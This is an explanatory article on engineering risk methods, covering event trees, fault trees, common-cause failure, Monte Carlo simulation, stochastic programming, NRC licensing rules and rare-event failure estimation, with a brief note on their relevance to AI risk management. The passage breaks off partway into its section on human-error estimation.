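# Event trees, system simulation and stochastic programming: formal methods for engineering risk and their use for AI

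## What are these methods for?

Event trees, system simulation and stochastic programming are families of formal methods that engineers use to make decisions about failures. They are most useful when a failure is too rare or too damaging to learn about by waiting for it to happen. For example, a nuclear reactor that melts down on average once in 10,000 years and one that melts down once in 100,000 years will almost certainly both run for 30 years without a meltdown, so their operating records would not show which is safer.

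Testing has the same difficulty, which Kaplan (1997) illustrates with laboratory mice in *The Words of Risk Analysis*. If a hundred mice receive a small dose of a chemical and none falls ill, the experimenter can conclude that illness is not common at that dose, but would need thousands of mice to estimate the actual rate.

Engineers estimate the frequency of a rare event by breaking it into more common ones. Whole reactors seldom fail, but their parts fail more often, and operators count those failures. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists 214 failures in 75,452 demands on emergency diesel generators, or about one in 350. Analysts combine many such figures in a model of how the parts work together, then use it to calculate a frequency for an accident that nobody has seen. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does this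 for a whole system, listing its accident scenarios and estimating the frequency and consequence of each. Most of the arguments about these methods begin with the fact that a PRA's result depends on the model as well as the counts.

### Three questions about risk

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat carries a large risk, but crossing it in an ocean liner carries a small one because the liner is a safeguard. In their account, analysing a risk means answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

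Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan gives the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01 percent and consequences of $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and a damaged reputation. Damage can thus have several components, and the definition does not require the analyst to convert injuries into dollars. Kaplan also advises starting with a clear description of the scenario in which everything goes as planned, and then writing down the failures.

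Many people define risk more briefly as probability multiplied by consequence. The product is the expected loss, and TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* notes that it has units such as euros per year. A traveller with an $800 phone and a 5 percent chance of theft each year has an expected loss of $40 a year. Insurance at $90 a year would cost more, on average, than the loss it covers. When there are several scenarios, the expected loss is the sum of their products.

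Kaplan and Garrick call this definition misleading, because it equates a rare, severe accident with a frequent, minor one. A warehouse with three possible accidents shows the problem. The numbers are invented, and at most one of the accidents happens in a year.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $100 | 1.101% |
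| Large fire | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $1,000 | 0.101% |
| Explosion | 1 in 100,000 | $50 million | $500 | 0.001% |

The expected loss is $1,600 a year. A second warehouse with a leaking roof that ruins exactly $1,600 of stock every year has the same expected loss, but only the first warehouse can bankrupt its owner. The last column shows this difference by sorting the scenarios by severity and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst. Plotting these sums against the size of the loss gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. They treat the whole curve as the risk and the expected loss as only its average. However, two curves can cross, and then neither design is plainly safer. Ranking them then requires either judging by eye or reducing each curve to a single number, which loses information.

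Critics of an early reactor study raised a more serious objection. They argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the dangerous scenarios are the ones the analysts did not think of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this and propose adding a category, "other", for every scenario not on the list. Its probability has to be estimated from evidence, like that of any other category, and that evidence always includes the fact that no scenario in "other" has happened yet.

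The proposal turns a rhetorical question into a numerical one, but its evidence is weak for the rarest scenarios, where it matters most. A thousand years of combined reactor operation without an unforeseen accident makes a frequency of one per hundred years very implausible, but it hardly distinguishes one per 10,000 years from one per million years. For the rarest scenarios, the number in the "other" row therefore depends mainly on what the analyst believed beforehand.

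### Frequency, probability and two kinds of uncertainty

"Likelihood" in the second question covers two ideas, frequency and probability. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. A frequency is a fact about the world that anyone can, in principle, measure. They use "probability" for a degree of confidence. To give it a scale, they imagine a blindfolded draw from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. They define "probability 0.632" as the confidence a person has that the coupon will be numbered 632 or less. Someone who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow has the same confidence that it will win, even though the race will take place only once.

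This lets engineers assign probabilities to single events, such as a mission to Mars, for which no frequency exists. Kaplan and Garrick argue that people need probability precisely when they have too little data, although people often give that as a reason not to use it.

The drawback is that risk now depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have called reaching inside safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they hold that two rational people with identical information must arrive at identical probabilities, so risk is not a matter of taste. This is convincing for coupons in a basket but harder to apply to two engineers with different careers, who never have identical information and may have no agreed way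 of turning experience into a number.

Engineers also divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation, like the fall of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, like not knowing whether a die is loaded. The NRC gives the example of a safety relief valve, which opens to release excess pressure. Uncertainty about how many times a particular valve will operate before it fails is aleatory, while uncertainty about the true failure rate of such valves is epistemic, and more testing will reduce it.

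A coin example shows why the two need separate treatment. Suppose that half the coins in a bag are fair and half have heads on both sides. Someone draws one coin at random and tosses it ten times. The probability of heads on the first toss is 75 percent (half of 50 percent plus half of 100 percent), the same as for a bent coin known to land heads 75 percent of the time. But the probability of ten heads in a row is 5.6 percent for the bent coin and slightly more than 50 percent for the coin from the bag, because all ten tosses depend on which coin was drawn. Similarly, if engineers misjudge the failure rate of a part used throughout a fleet of aircraft, they misjudge it for every aircraft at once. An analysis that treats the error as independent in each aircraft will understate the chance of many failures.

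Epistemic uncertainty can also swamp the answer for a single structure. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, work through a structure with an average strength of 50 units and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 10. The load on it averages 20 units with a standard deviation of 4. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the structure fails when the load exceeds the strength. The probability of failure is then

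P = Φ(−(50 − 20) / √(10² + 4²)) = Φ(−2.79) ≈ 0.0027,

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. That is about 1 in 370. Now suppose that the engineers measured only a few samples and that the true average strength is 45. The same formula gives about 1 in 100. With a true average of 55 it gives about 1 in 1,700. An error of 10 percent in one input has moved the result by a factor of four or five in either direction. Li and colleagues therefore want analysts to report a range or a distribution for the failure probability instead of a single figure. Kaplan and Garrick had made the same move with the risk curve in 1981, replacing it with a family of curves, so that a reader can look up, for instance, the frequency of a given loss that the analysts are 90 percent confident the true one does not exceed.

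The border between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the modeller's judgement. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. For example, how a crack spreads through a weld depends on the local make-up of the metal. The NRC lecture treats that make-up as chance variation when the weld is picked at random from a plant, but an inspector could in principle determine it for one particular weld. The distinction is useful in practice because it shows where further research could reduce uncertainty.

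### What each method does

An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a power cut at a hospital, and follows it forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. The backup generator may or may not start, and the batteries may or may not last until the power returns. Each path through the tree is one scenario, and its frequency is the frequency of power cuts multiplied by the probabilities along the path. A companion diagram, the fault tree, works backwards from a single failure, such as the generator not starting, to the combinations of causes that produce it.

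The event tree shows only whether the batteries last, which in the hospital depends on the length of the power cut, the number of patients on ventilators and when the fuel runs out. System simulation computes how such quantities change and affect one another over time. Analysts often run the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs (Monte Carlo simulation) and count the runs in which the wards lose power.

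Stochastic programming, unlike the two calculations above, can be used to choose what the hospital should buy. It searches for the number of generators and amount of stored fuel that minimize the sum of today's price and the expected cost across all the scenarios. The hospital has to buy before it knows which power cuts will come, but it can take some corrective action afterwards, called recourse, such as hiring a mobile generator at a high price.

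The event tree lists the scenarios, simulation computes how they unfold, and stochastic programming selects the action. A simulation can supply the probability that the batteries last, which the tree needs at one of its branches, and the stochastic program can take its scenarios and their probabilities from both. Errors also carry over from one method to the next. If the tree omits flooding of the generator room, the stochastic program may well put both generators in the basement, because it will choose the cheapest plan without accounting for that risk.

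### Where the methods came from

The three methods developed separately. Monte Carlo simulation began at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who was recovering from an illness, tried to work out the chance of winning a game of Canfield solitaire. Eckhardt (1987) quotes his recollection that, after much effort with combinatorics, he wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the wins. John von Neumann applied the idea to neutrons moving through fissile material, following them one random collision at a time. In 1947 he estimated that the early electronic computer ENIAC would take about five hours to follow 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each. Ulam's colleague Metropolis (1987), in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, recalls suggesting the name and adds that Enrico Fermi had used the same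 technique in Rome in the early 1930s. Stochastic programming began in military and industrial planning. Planners usually handled uncertainty by adding generous allowances for things like wear and travel time, which Dantzig (1955), in *Recent Advances in Linear Programming*, calls "fat". Dantzig, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, argued that such plans can be far from the best when supplies are short, and showed how to minimise expected cost instead. His *Linear Programming under Uncertainty*, from the same year, divides a plan into stages and requires the planner to fix only the first in advance. The British statistician E. M. L. Beale also published on the problem in 1955. Fault trees come from Bell Telephone Laboratories, where, according to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns developed them around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile.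 The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined fault trees with event trees, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRA Procedures Guide* (1983) describes it as the first major application of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) techniques.

People who work on AI risk now look to these methods because the harms that worry them most have little or no historical record. They also do so because, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues, a score for what an AI model can do is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace one. Regulation is another reason, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks.

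## How does an event tree turn an accident into numbers?

An analyst uses an event tree to work out what can happen after a single initiating event and how likely it is, which are the first two of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. The arithmetic is only multiplication and addition. Choosing what to put in the tree is harder, and so is noticing when two safeguards can fail for the same reason.

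### Building the tree

The example in this section is a fictional chemical plant with invented numbers. Its reactor runs a reaction that gives off heat, and a flow of cold water carries the heat away. If the cooling stops, the contents heat up, the reaction speeds up and gives off more heat, and eventually the vessel can burst. Chemical engineers call this a runaway reaction. The plant has three safeguards: a high-temperature alarm, an operator who shuts the process down on hearing it, and an automatic quench, which floods the vessel with cold liquid. The quench ruins the batch but prevents the runaway.

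The analyst first chooses an initiating event, here the loss of cooling, which happens 0.1 times a year on average. *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications*, an NRC training course (Calley and Knudsen, 2016), lists ways to find initiating events, including operating records, risk studies of other plants, systematic reviews of how each part can fail, and expert judgement. A stopped pump and a blocked pipe can share one tree if the same safeguards respond identically to both, but a fire that could also destroy the alarm cables needs its own tree.

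The analyst then lists the safeguards and defines success for each. The quench has two pumps, and whether success requires one or both depends on how much liquid the reaction needs. In this plant, one pump is enough. In nuclear studies, engineers often settle such questions by calculating flows and temperatures.

The analyst lists the safeguards across the top of the tree, as far as possible in the order they come into play. The path splits at each one, by convention upwards for success and downwards for failure. Three safeguards with two states each would make eight paths, but the analyst prunes the branches that make no difference, which leaves five. If the alarm fails, the operator has nothing to respond to, and if the operator shuts the reactor down, the quench is not needed.

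Each branch has a probability conditional on everything earlier along its path. The alarm fails with probability 0.01, an operator who hears it fails to act with probability 0.1, and the quench fails with probability 0.02. Only the initiating event has a frequency, measured per year, so multiplying it by the probabilities along a path gives that path's frequency per year.

| Alarm | Operator | Quench | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
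|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Acts | Not needed | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.9 | 0.0891 | Safe shutdown |
| Works | Fails | Works | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.98 | 0.009702 | Lost batch |
| Works | Fails | Fails | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.02 | 0.000198 | Runaway |
| Fails | No warning | Works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.98 | 0.00098 | Lost batch |
| Fails | No warning | Fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.00002 | Runaway |

Finally, the analyst groups the paths that have the same outcome and adds up their frequencies. The reactor shuts down safely 0.0891 times a year, loses a batch 0.0107 times a year and runs away 0.000218 times a year, or about once in 4,600 years. The three figures should add up to 0.1, the frequency of the initiating event. If they do not, a branch is missing or wrong. Over a plant life of 30 years, the chance of at least one runaway is 1 − e^(−0.000218 × 30), or about 0.65 percent.

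The frequencies of the separate paths are often more useful than their total. More than 90 percent of the runaway frequency comes from the third row, in which the alarm sounds but the operator does not act. A perfect alarm would therefore make runaways only about 8 percent less frequent, while halving the operator's failure probability would make them 45 percent less frequent.

Splitting each safeguard into success and failure leaves out some of what can go wrong. The operator in this tree can only act or fail to act, but a real operator might decide that the alarm is faulty and also switch off the quench. Calley and Knudsen call this an error of commission, and say that analysts normally model only the simplest ones because they lack good ways to identify the rest or assign them probabilities. Such an error can defeat several safeguards at once, so leaving it out tends to make the estimate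 too low.

### Fault trees and cut sets

If nobody has tested the quench often enough to count its failures, the analyst can use a fault tree to derive the figure of 0.02 from the failure probabilities of its parts. "The quench fails" goes at the top, and the analyst works down through the possible causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. The quench fails if its temperature sensor fails, its valve sticks, or both of its pumps fail.

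These three possibilities are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that are enough to cause the failure at the top. A broken sensor together with a stuck valve would also stop the quench, but that combination is not minimal, since either failure is enough by itself. The sensor fails with probability 0.005, the valve with 0.007 and each pump with 0.09. Adding up the cut sets gives

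P(quench fails) ≈ 0.005 + 0.007 + (0.09 × 0.09) = 0.0201.

The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together. The exact figure is 0.01997, and both round to 0.02. The approximation is good only when the probabilities are small.

Each pump fails about 13 times as often as the valve, but the pair adds only slightly more than the valve to the total, because both pumps have to fail. This assumes that one pump is enough. If the quench needed both, each pump would be a cut set by itself. The quench would then fail about 18 percent of the time, and runaways would be about nine times as frequent, at 0.002 a year. A mistake about what counts as success can therefore matter more than a large error in a component's failure rate.

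In larger systems the same part can appear in several places, and the analyst has to simplify the logic before putting in any numbers. Calley and Knudsen use the example of an electric motor that fails to stop. Two control circuits can each stop it. Each has its own switch, but both draw power from the same supply. If D is the failure of the supply and S₁ and S₂ are the failures of the switches, both circuits fail when

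(D or S₁) and (D or S₂) = D or (S₁ and S₂).

Both circuits share the supply, so the algebra reduces its failure to a cut set by itself. In the paper's figures, the supply fails with probability 0.0001 and each switch with 0.01, so the probability of losing both circuits is about 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Multiplying the two circuits' separate failure probabilities, 0.0101 each, would give about 0.0001, half the right answer.

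Software does this algebra for real plants. The full list of cut sets is usually too long to handle, so analysts set a probability below which the program discards them. A combination of three or four failures is likely to be discarded if the failures are independent, but it may be among the most probable cut sets if they have a common cause.

### When safeguards share a cause

Suppose the designers of the chemical plant save money by replacing the separate temperature sensors for the alarm and the quench with one shared sensor. The sensor accounts for 0.005 of the alarm's failure probability of 0.01, and the wiring and the horn account for the rest. Each component, and each safeguard considered separately, is as reliable as before.

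A dead sensor now disables both the alarm and the quench. This alone causes 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 runaways a year. Cases in which the sensor works but other failures defeat the safeguards add about 0.00016, for a total of about 0.00066 a year, or once in 1,500 years. Runaways have become three times as frequent, although no component's failure rate has changed.

The error would enter the tree through the conditional probabilities. With separate sensors, the quench fails 2 percent of the time whether or not the alarm has sounded. If the alarm and quench share a sensor, a silent alarm is evidence that the sensor has failed, and the quench fails on that branch about 51 percent of the time. The path on which both fail becomes 25 times as frequent. If the alarm has sounded, the shared sensor must be working, and the quench fails only 1.5 percent of the time. An analyst who still writes 0.02 on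 both branches will get the wrong answer from correct component data. The same mistake could lead the plant to spend money on the wrong equipment. Even a valve and pumps that never failed would leave 0.0005 runaways a year, more than twice the frequency in the original design, whereas adding a second sensor would restore the original frequency.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for the same reason. They can draw some shared causes directly. A fire or flood can be an initiating event, and a shared sensor, power supply or water tank can appear in every fault tree that depends on it. Other shared causes are harder to draw because nobody has identified them yet. Two pumps may have the same design flaw, or a technician may make the same mistake in servicing both. Calley and Knudsen use "common-cause failure" only for failures from these unidentified causes,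 which analysts allow for statistically.

The simplest allowance is the beta-factor model. If Q is a component's total failure probability, a fraction β of it comes from causes that disable the whole group of identical components at once. The rest is independent. For two components, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ.

In Calley and Knudsen's example, a type of pump failed to start 47 times in about 15,667 attempts, so the failure probability Q is 0.003. Ten of the 47 failures had a common cause, so the common-cause fraction β is 10/47, or about 0.21. Two independent pumps would both fail about once in 110,000 attempts. The beta-factor model gives about once in 1,600, some 70 times as often, and nearly all of that probability comes from the term βQ. In this model, adding a second pump cuts the failure probability by a factor of about five, compared with more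 than 300 if the pumps were independent, and a third identical pump would reduce it very little further.

An emergency cooling system from the same course shows the effect of shared causes on a whole system. Water must flow from a tank through one of two pump lines and then through one of three motor-operated valves. With the course's component figures and no shared causes, the system fails about once in 6,500 demands. A β of 0.1 for the pumps and for each kind of valve that has duplicates raises this to about once in 700. The change is largest for the motor-operated valves, which each fail with probability 0.003. The chance of losing all three is 0.000000027 if they fail independently and about 0.0003 with this β, so a program that discarded their joint failure as negligible based on the first figure would have removed one of the main ways for the system to fail.

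The beta-factor model is crude for groups of three or more components, because a shared cause in the model disables either all of them or none. The NRC's plant models use the more detailed alpha-factor model, which has a separate parameter for each number of components that fail together. Both models need data on shared failures, which are scarcer than data on single failures.

Estimates of how often a safety system fails can differ widely when experts disagree about shared causes of failure. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, experts disputed how often a reactor would fail to shut down after an ordinary disturbance, such as an interruption in its water supply. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Assuming that failures are independent can produce such a figure, since five independent devices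 that each fail once in a thousand times would all fail together once in a quadrillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's reactor safety committee, estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand demands. He allowed for shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, and one such defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

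A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama soon provided another real case. On 22 March 1975, workers sealing air leaks where cables passed through a wall used a candle to look for draughts, and the flame ignited the foam sealant. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Some of these served emergency cooling systems that were meant to back one another up, but the cables for those systems ran close together. One reactor, Unit 1, lost its emergency core cooling systems. Its operators prevented fuel damage by lowering the pressure in the reactor and using pumps intended for other purposes to keep the fuel covered with water.

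An analyst who treated those cooling systems as independent would have multiplied several small probabilities and concluded that losing them all was almost impossible. That calculation would have left out the shared cause, a candle fire that damaged the cables of several systems at once. The NRC later wrote fire protection rules that require plants to separate or shield the cables of redundant systems, which removes the shared cause without making any pump or valve more reliable.

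### How the Reactor Safety Study joined the two trees

The Reactor Safety Study was nearly finished when the Browns Ferry fire happened. In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, had chosen Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the study. According to Wellock, it employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars.

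Earlier studies had estimated the consequences of an accident, but their estimates of its probability differed widely. A 1957 study estimated that an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, and relied on a poll of experts for the likelihood. In the 1960s, one contractor used the limited operating data to estimate that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. A second estimate, based on judgement and failure data, put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered these estimates useless.

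Wellock considers the pairing of event trees with fault trees the study's key innovation. A single fault tree for "radiation reaches the public" would be too large to follow, because it would have to include every system in the plant and every order in which they could fail. An event tree keeps track of the order. It starts with an event such as a pipe break, then branches on whether the reactor shuts down, whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the containment building holds. The failure of each safeguard becomes the top of a fault tree, which the analyst breaks down into pumps, valves and human actions for which some data exist.

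The analyst also has to combine the fault trees along a path of the event tree before calculating probabilities, so that a shared part appears as a single cut set, as the power supply does in the motor example. Calculating each fault tree's probability separately and copying only that number into the event tree hides shared parts, as it did with the sensor in the chemical plant.

Analysts still divide the work in a similar way, into three levels. Level 1 ends with the frequency of damage to the reactor core. Level 2 follows the damage through the containment building to a release of radioactive material. Level 3 covers the weather, the evacuation, and the effects on health and property. Between the first two levels, analysts group the accident paths into "plant damage states", such as a small pipe break with the cooling pumps out of action but repairable. Level 2 can then start from a few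 dozen states instead of hundreds of paths.

The results of the 1974 draft study surprised even the team. It put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000. In 1973 Rasmussen had given the AEC a rough estimate of one in a million for a core-melt accident with serious health consequences, the figure regulators were used to. The main contributors were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. Regulators had paid most attention to large pipe breaks, which they treated as the worst accident a plant had to withstand. Critics attacked the study's numbers fiercely, but the ranking of contributors did not depend on an exact total.

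### Bow-ties and layers of protection

A full set of trees takes months of specialist work, and many companies use simpler methods derived from them.

A bow-tie diagram joins a simplified fault tree on the left to a simplified event tree on the right at a central event where control is lost. For the chemical plant, the central event might be "the reactor overheats". On the left are causes, such as a stopped pump or a blocked pipe, and barriers that prevent them, such as pump maintenance. On the right are the lost batch and the runaway, with the alarm, the operator and the quench as barriers between the central event and these outcomes. The diagram fits on one page, and people unfamiliar with logic gates can use it to check whether a barrier exists and who looks after it.

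The simplification usually removes the AND and OR gates and the probabilities. It also tends to hide dependence between barriers. A bow-tie for the cheaper plant would show the alarm and the quench as separate barriers, even though they share a sensor. Careful users add notes about what could weaken each barrier, and these would include the shared sensor if somebody thought of it.

Layer-of-protection analysis, common in the chemical industry, uses the same multiplication as an event tree but follows only one path, from a single cause to a single consequence. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the cause by the failure probability of each independent layer of protection, usually rounding the figures to powers of ten, and compares the result with the frequency the company has decided to tolerate. If the result is higher, the gap shows how reliable an additional safeguard has to be.

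For the original chemical plant, the analyst might count the alarm and operator together as one layer that fails with probability 0.1. This gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0002 runaways a year, close to the event tree's 0.00022. The method leaves out the lost batch because it follows only the path on which every layer fails.

The method deals with common-cause failure by counting a layer only if it is independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. When the alarm and the quench share a sensor, a strict analyst counts only one of them. Counting the quench alone gives 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 runaways a year, about three times the correct figure of 0.00066. If the company tolerates one runaway in 10,000 years, the analyst will ask for another layer that fails no more than once in 20 demands. The rule is cautious only if the analyst knows about the shared sensor. An analyst who overlooks it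 will count both layers and get 0.0002, about a third of the correct figure.

### Where engineers use event trees

Analysts often use event trees to work out what could happen after a leak at a process plant. If flammable gas escapes and ignites at once, it burns as a jet. If it ignites later, it may explode or burn as a cloud, and if it never ignites, it disperses. Each outcome endangers a different area, so analysts can use the tree's results directly to map risk around the site. US workplace safety rules require a hazard analysis for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, but they leave the choice of method open and do not require event trees. They list fault trees among the acceptable methods.

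The US Bureau of Reclamation and the US Army Corps of Engineers use event trees to break a dam failure into steps that engineers can discuss separately. One common tree covers water eroding an earth dam from within. It has six steps: the reservoir is high, a flaw lets water through, the flow begins to carry soil away, the filter layers do not stop it, the hole grows, and the people on site fail to intervene in time. Engineers estimate the probabilities of many of these steps by judgement, since few dams have failed in exactly this way.

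NASA uses PRA for crewed spaceflight, including the space shuttle and the International Space Station. A tree might begin with a small meteoroid hitting the station, then branch on whether it pierces the hull, whether the crew can seal off the damaged module, and whether they can reach a vehicle that will take them home.

Nuclear power has the most explicit legal requirements. In the United States, eCFR's *Maintenance of records, making of reports* requires holders of a combined licence, which covers building and operating a reactor, to have a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) covering levels 1 and 2 before they first load fuel. They must upgrade it every four years until the plant closes permanently, and extend it to all operating modes and initiating events by the time they apply to renew the licence. Most US reactors are older and have a different kind of licence. Their owners also have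 risk assessments, largely because the NRC asked them in 1988 to examine every plant for vulnerabilities to severe accidents.

Part 53, a new and optional licensing route, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a comparison of the rules by the law firm K&L Gates, describes PRA as largely complementary under the two older routes and central under the new one, where it affects which equipment counts as safety-critical and how the plant plans for emergencies. However, the NRC's *Part 53* allows applicants to use other systematic risk evaluations instead of PRA, or a combination.

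Part 53 also drops the single-failure criterion, an older rule that a safety system must still work after any one of its components has failed. In fault-tree terms, the criterion forbids cut sets with only one member, however improbable they are. It is easy to check and does not depend on probability estimates, but it offers little protection against a defect shared by two pumps. The NRC replaces it with an overall judgement based on risk evaluations, several layers of defence and monitoring of the plant's performance. This approach can catch the shared defect if the analysts have allowed for it.

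Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The first major change to the reactor rules finalised under the order came in October 2026 and lets applicants for commercial licences reuse analyses and test data from government reactor programmes (Hale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). A broader proposal from July, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants under the older routes propose risk-based alternatives to prescriptive criteria. It would also let plant owners use calculated risk results to show that a modification causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency.

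The same proposal would give legal effect to the first number in an event tree, the frequency of the initiating event. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting in August, explains that regulators would classify events by this frequency. More frequent events would need the traditional conservative analysis, and rarer ones a more realistic analysis with fewer pessimistic assumptions. The rarest would need no regulatory treatment unless another regulation requires the plant to evaluate them. An error in the estimated frequency of an earthquake or a pipe break could therefore put the event in the wrong category before anyone has examined the safeguards. As of August, the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

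## Where do the probabilities come from when failures are rare?

The probabilities in the chemical plant's event tree were invented. In a real study, analysts take probabilities from operating records, tests, methods for estimating human error, and expert judgement. Most large studies use all four. The NRC, for example, has asked experts to estimate how often a large pipe break would happen, because almost no nuclear plant has had one.

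### Operating records

For equipment that sits idle until needed, such as a backup generator, the analyst divides the number of failures by the number of demands. For equipment that runs continuously, the analyst divides failures by running hours to get a failure rate.

Some equipment can fail while it is idle, and nobody finds out until the next test. If the tests are regular, a hidden failure lasts for half the interval between them on average, so the probability that the equipment is broken when needed is about half the failure rate multiplied by the interval. A valve that fails once in 100,000 hours will be broken 0.4 percent of the time if the plant tests it monthly and 4.4 percent if yearly. A probability copied from a plant with a different test schedule can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, even if the valves are identical.

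Calley and Knudsen list other problems with records. Two databases may count the same failure twice, or one may treat a pump's circuit breaker as part of the pump while the other does not. Staff may declare a pump inoperable for administrative reasons even though it would have run. Most studies also assume that failure rates stay constant, although new equipment often fails more in its first months and old equipment wears out.

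### What a failure-free record proves

Suppose that a safeguard has worked in all *n* of its trials. If it fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other trials, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure probability were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound and the formula the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because it has not yet harmed a patient.

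A hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure probability is below 3 percent. To support a claim of one in a million, a plant would need about three million trials without a failure, which would take 250,000 years if it tested its safeguard once a month. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. The trials also have to resemble the real demands. Three million tests of a quench system with clean water would reveal little about how it performs when the pipes are half blocked.

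The upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate when someone has to make a choice. Suppose a plant's current valve is known to fail once in 100 demands, and a new model has passed all 100 of its tests. The rule of three gives the new valve an upper bound of 3 percent. A buyer who compares that bound with the old valve's 1 percent will keep the old valve, although the new one is probably better. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that attempts to be conservative can backfire in this way, and conclude that it is better to be "candid than conservative".

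*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds makes the distortion worse. If two independent safeguards have each passed 100 trials, multiplying their bounds gives a joint failure probability of 0.0009. An analyst who began by treating every failure probability as equally likely would now put the chance that the true joint figure is higher at less than 1 percent, whereas each separate bound allowed a 5 percent chance of being exceeded.

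### Combining a plant's record with everyone else's

Most plants have too few failures of their own to estimate a failure rate, but other plants use similar equipment. In Bayesian updating, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on the similar equipment, and then updates it with the plant's own record.

The NRC's count of diesel generator failures, about one in 350 demands, can serve as an example. Suppose that the analyst gives this prior the same weight as one failure in 350 demands at the plant itself, and that the plant's generator has failed once in 50 demands. The updated average is

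(1 + 1) / (350 + 50) = 2/400, or one in 200.

The plant's record alone would have given one in 50, and the industry's alone one in 350. After the update, the analyst is 90 percent confident that the true figure lies between about one in 1,100 and one in 85. If the generator had started all 50 times, the updated average would have been one in 400, which is more useful than an estimate of zero.

The weight an analyst gives the prior depends on a judgement about how much plants differ. The NRC's figure comes from 75,452 demands. If the prior were given that full weight, the estimate would be one in 351, and the plant's own failure would barely affect it. That would be right only if every generator in the industry had the same failure probability, so analysts usually make the prior wide enough to cover the variation between plants.

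Swiss guidelines require nuclear plants to update their failure data in this way. The calculation can be awkward when the industry's data do not fit a convenient distribution. Kasperek's *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization* describes how the Leibstadt plant converts these data into a form that needs only simple formulas.

An analyst with no similar equipment to draw on might try a "non-informative" prior, which is supposed to express ignorance. Several such priors exist, and their results differ most when there are no failures. After 100 trials without a failure, three common ones give average failure probabilities of about 1 percent, 0.5 percent and zero. Winkler and colleagues regard this difference as one reason to put real knowledge into the prior.

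### Estimating human error

Operators' mistakes are harder to count than pump failures, because the emergencies that matter most are rare and no two are quite alike. Analysts use human-reliability methods to estimate the probability of a mistake from those of errors in simpler actions. The best known is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain developed at Sandia National Laboratories.

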